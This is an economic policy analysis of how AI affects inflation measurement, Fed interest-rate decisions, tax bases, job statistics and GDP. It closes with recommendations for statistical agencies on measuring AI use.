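The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Under this rule, each extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. Central bankers treat such rules only as a guide. The table applies the rule to several possible corrections of the software index.

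| Correction to software prices | Change in core inflation, points | Change in the rule's rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| BEA's new index, year to May 2026 (UBS estimate) | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| No change in software prices, year to May | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Software prices still falling 5.3 percent a year, year to May | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| A quarter of AI benchmark gains counted as quality, four months to March | −0.33 | −0.50 |
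| Software prices still falling 5.3 percent a year, four months to March | −0.73 | −1.10 |

The last two rows use the annualised four-month figures from Barbarino and colleagues, which make a short surge look like a lasting one. Over a full year, the correction corresponds to about a quarter of a percentage point, the size of an ordinary Fed move. The Richmond Fed likewise found that software added just over 0.15 percentage points to yearly headline inflation in May.

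AI also causes real inflation, which the Fed shouldn't correct for as if it were measurement error. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that electricity costs, pushed up partly by data centres, will add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to headline PCE inflation. That is about as much as software added.

The stock market boom also distorted the index. If an investor pays a manager 1 percent of a $100,000 portfolio and share prices rise 20 percent, the fee goes from $1,000 to $1,200. Axios explains that the old method counted this as a 20 percent price increase. BEA's September package also dealt with portfolio management.

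A mistake about productivity could have a larger effect. If officials wrongly believe that AI has raised potential growth by 1 point a year for two years, they will think the economy can produce 2 percent more than it can, and the rule will give an interest rate 1 point too low. If they miss a real increase of the same size, the rate will be 1 point too high.

Both results assume that officials leave the 2 at the start of the rule unchanged. It stands for the neutral rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down. Faster growth tends to raise the neutral rate. If officials raised the 2 by 1 point because of their mistaken belief, the two errors would cancel out after two years.

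### What Fed officials said in 2026

Fed officials disagree about whether AI is a reason to cut rates. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, which might allow lower rates. According to FedScoop, he told Congress in July that AI would probably make the country "richer" and "more productive". In November he spent more time on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price increases and had signalled support for higher rates.

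Fed governor Michael Barr reached a different conclusion in February in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). He expects that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He accepts that a lasting productivity gain would let wages and output grow without adding to inflation. But firms would also want more money to invest, and households expecting higher wages might save less. Both would raise the neutral rate, and Barr had already modestly raised his own estimate of it.

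These views may describe different stages of the same boom. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026), John Williams, president of the New York Fed, discusses earlier shifts in productivity growth and makes no forecasts about AI. In the paper's model simulations, faster productivity growth lowers firms' costs and holds down inflation while people are slow to recognise it. Real interest rates rise later, as people come to expect higher incomes. If everyone recognised the change immediately, inflation would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points and real rates would rise at once. The result also depends on the model. In simulations that Fed staff prepared for a policy meeting in February 2000, near the end of the computer boom, demand grew faster than supply at first, so rates had to rise sooner.

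Policymakers have been slow to recognise changes in trend productivity growth in the past. US productivity growth weakened in the early 1970s, but the White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually for most of the decade, then cut it sharply in 1979. Williams therefore favours policies that work tolerably well whether or not the trend has changed.

In *The AI Moment?*, a February speech, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly said most studies of the whole economy had found limited evidence that AI had affected productivity. Cutting interest rates because of AI would therefore mean relying on a forecast rather than a measured gain.

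Warsh has set up a task force to advise the Fed on these questions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), its leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and the economist Charles Jones, who is at Anthropic while on leave from Stanford. All three work for companies with a financial interest in AI's success, which is a reason to check their conclusions against independent data.

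### Taxes and budgets

Korinek and McKelvey worry that AI will shrink the tax base by replacing workers, since rich countries depend heavily on income and payroll taxes. They argue that a finance ministry that bases a ten-year forecast on conventional statistics will underestimate this risk and be unprepared to share AI's gains in other ways, such as through a public wealth fund. They suggest tracking the AI sector's productive capacity as well as its revenue.

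People pay tax on nominal incomes, which quality adjustment does not change. If statisticians revise inflation from 2.3 to 2 percent and real growth from 2 to 2.3 percent, nominal income, and with it the tax base, still grows by about 4.3 percent. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, real AI GDP grew about 27-fold in 2025, while estimated revenue from AI services grew 2.4-fold. A sales tax on those services would therefore have raised 2.4 times as much as the year before.

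Price indexes affect budgets where governments use them to adjust benefits and tax brackets. US law uses versions of the consumer price index for this, and software has a weight of only 0.035 percent in them. Even if the index overstated software inflation by 20 percentage points, the error would raise benefits by less than 0.01 percent.

How income divides between labour and capital matters more for revenue. Suppose a government collects 30 percent of labour income and 15 percent of capital income. If labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 55 percent, revenue falls from 24 to 23.25 percent of national income. National income would have to be 3.2 percent higher to make up the loss. Finance ministries can already follow labour's share and payroll tax receipts without measuring AI.

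These figures move only once the damage has begun, while computing capacity grows beforehand, as Korinek and McKelvey could reply. But capacity doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that production statistics alone aren't enough to determine whether AI use will become widespread.

Their case is stronger for a tax on AI itself, because a government needs to know what it would be taxing. At 5 percent, a tax on the $164 billion of AI services they estimate for 2025 would raise about $8 billion. But their estimate includes free use, from which a sales tax would collect nothing. A tax on computing would have a base of about $219 billion, but only if it also covered companies that run their own chips, and the government would have to decide what that computing was worth. Companies might also move their computing abroad. An AI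 satellite account would help with all of these estimates if it reported nominal sales and where the computing took place.

Some gains may appear mainly as wealth. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports economist Michael Spence's view that AI's transformation of the economy may barely show up in statistics but could widen wealth inequality. GDP leaves out capital gains, so a government that wants to know who benefits from higher share prices needs data on who owns the shares.

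Forecasting mistakes in either direction can lead to bad budget decisions. A government that wrongly expects wages to collapse may raise taxes or cut services unnecessarily, and one that overestimates growth from AI may borrow more than it can comfortably repay.

### Jobs

Labour departments need to know which jobs are disappearing, and US data show this late or only roughly. Goldschlag notes that the monthly Current Population Survey covers more than 65,000 households, too few to follow a group as small as programmers aged 22 to 25. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators are based on millions of payroll records but come out about nine months late and don't include occupations. If an insurer replaced half its claims handlers with AI, the payroll data would show that it employed fewer people but not which jobs had gone.

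Even with detailed data, researchers can disagree about how AI affects employment. Goldschlag describes a study of payroll records that found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. Two other studies found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT came out, and another found that working from home predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did. In the Census Bureau's survey, more than 95 percent of firms said AI had not affected their employment, and about half of the rest reported an increase.

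Some lost work may never appear as layoffs. Goldschlag cites research on customers of the expense management company Ramp. It found that firms that relied more on online freelance marketplaces cut their spending there as they spent more on AI. A freelancer who loses half her clients still has work, so she may not count as unemployed.

Acting too late can do lasting harm. Barr cites research that found people who start their careers in a weak job market can earn less for years. Blaming AI too readily can also lead policymakers to choose the wrong remedy. Retraining young programmers, for example, won't help much if employers stopped hiring them because of high interest rates. Barr points out that the Fed has a similar problem. Lower rates can help in an ordinary downturn but can't bring back jobs that technology has permanently removed, and officials may struggle to tell at the time which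 one they are facing.

### Giving AI credit without evidence

Governments that subsidise AI also need to know whether the subsidies work. Brookings suggests judging a tax credit for AI adoption partly by its proposed index of AI use. Heavy use could then justify continued support even if productivity growth stayed low.

If a government counts rising productivity as success and flat productivity as a sign of hidden benefits, almost no result would show that the tax credit had failed. It could learn more by giving the credit to randomly chosen firms a year early and comparing their output, hours and prices with those of firms still waiting. It should also decide in advance which results would lead it to end the credit.

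### Can GDP warn of very rapid AI progress?

GDP would probably give such a warning only after AI had spread widely. A new model raises output once firms have bought it, connected it to their systems and changed how they work. Until then, its main effect on GDP may be the spending on chips and buildings, which would be the same even if the model were useless.

AI companies' own use of their models is even harder to measure. Statisticians value a company's in-house research at cost. If a model did in a week what had taken researchers a year, and the company cut its research budget as a result, recorded investment would fall.

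Steady GDP growth is not evidence that AI is progressing slowly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US computing capacity for AI roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while GDP grew by 2 to 3 percent a year. They expect that if AI becomes a close substitute for labour, its effect could appear suddenly in the headline figures and catch central banks unprepared.

A rise in annual growth from 2 to 10 percent would be obvious within a few quarters, but by then governments would already be dealing with the consequences. For an earlier warning, they could test the capabilities of new models directly and ask AI companies how much of their research is done by AI. GDP is better for checking afterwards whether those capabilities changed the economy.

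### What should statistical agencies do first?

Reform has to start from what the statistical agencies can manage. Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, writes in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, ed., 2025) that new methods often take years to reach official statistics. BEA's major GDP revision of September 2023, for example, used data from the 2017 Economic Census. In 2019 the White House ordered agencies to support AI research and train workers for it, but as of 2023 the statistical agencies had received no money specifically for measuring AI's effects. Since January 2025 they have also faced cancelled contracts and layoffs.

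U.S. federal statistical agencies have very uneven resources. According to Potok, the Census Bureau has an annual budget of $1.5 billion and about 7,500 permanent staff, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics has $42 million and 52 people.

Falling response rates weaken the surveys that statistical agencies already run. About nine in ten households answered the Current Population Survey in the early 2010s, but fewer than seven in ten did in 2025. Goldschlag puts the response rate for the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main source on AI use, at 10 to 15 percent. Suppose 20 percent of firms use AI, and 12 percent of those firms reply, compared with 10 percent of the others. The survey would then estimate AI use at 23 percent, and contacting more firms would not correct the error.

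The government shutdown of October and November 2025 left permanent gaps in official statistics. BLS published neither a consumer price index nor an unemployment rate for October. The missing rent data held down measured housing inflation until April 2026, when the index caught up. Employ America, a research group, calculated core inflation over seven months so that the understatement and the later catch-up offset each other, and got an annual rate of 3.64 percent.

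The table compares the main proposals for measuring AI. They don't come with comparable budgets, so the costs are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Supporters | Cost | When results could arrive | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask detailed AI questions every year in existing business surveys | Goldschlag | Low | A month to two years after the period covered, depending on the survey | Routine approval of the questions |
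| Link the answers to payroll records | Goldschlag | Low | About nine months after the period covered, once the link exists | Little, because the Census Bureau holds both |
| Add occupations to payroll records | Goldschlag | Medium to high | After several years | Access to tax returns, or new reporting rules in each state |
| Match AI companies' customers to official records | Goldschlag | Medium | Depends on negotiations | Agreements with the companies |
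| Publish an index of AI use | Brookings | Medium | Frequently, once companies take part | Common standards, and cooperation or a legal duty to report |
| Build an AI satellite account | BEA and Brookings | Medium | BEA announced experimental figures for 2026 | Funding, but no change to GDP |
| Record AI separately in the core accounts | Brookings | High | After many years | New source data and international agreement |

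The first two proposals look like the best place to start. The Census Bureau has already tested many of the questions, and linking the answers to payrolls would show whether firms that use AI hire and dismiss people at different rates from other firms. The American Economic Association's Committee on Economic Statistics also gives priority to sustained, representative business surveys, according to Brookings. Surveys alone won't reveal AI that firms don't know they use, so customer lists from AI companies and software suppliers should come next.

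BEA could improve the price statistics at the same time by publishing the weights in its new software index, which would cost almost nothing. Brookings also proposes adjusting software prices for AI benchmark scores. That seems premature because the result depends so heavily on how much users benefit from a higher score.

The index of AI use would be quicker than a survey, but it is a poor first choice while AI providers can't tell who the final users are.

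### Should headline GDP change?

Korinek and McKelvey want a satellite account for AI that leaves headline GDP unchanged. One reason to prefer this is that the estimates are still uncertain. Recent indexes of AI prices fall by 7 to 94 percent a year, and using one in GDP could force large revisions later. Statisticians can publish several estimates side by side in a satellite account.

Headline GDP also has uses unrelated to welfare. Governments compare their debt with it because it roughly measures the income they can tax. Adding the estimated $183 billion that Americans gain from AI beyond what they pay would raise US GDP by about 0.6 percent. Debt would then look smaller relative to GDP, even though taxable income would not have changed.

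BEA should still correct GDP in the usual way when it finds a better price index for software or discovers that it recorded servers in the wrong category. Larger changes, such as treating data as an asset, work best when countries make them together, though many countries plan to make this change later than the United States.

Countries can share survey questions much sooner. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta already works with the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia on a survey of company executives. Goldschlag reports that about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, but only about four in ten expected no effect over the next three. Because the same survey covers all four countries, later rounds can show whether those expectations came true and whether any country differs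 from the rest.
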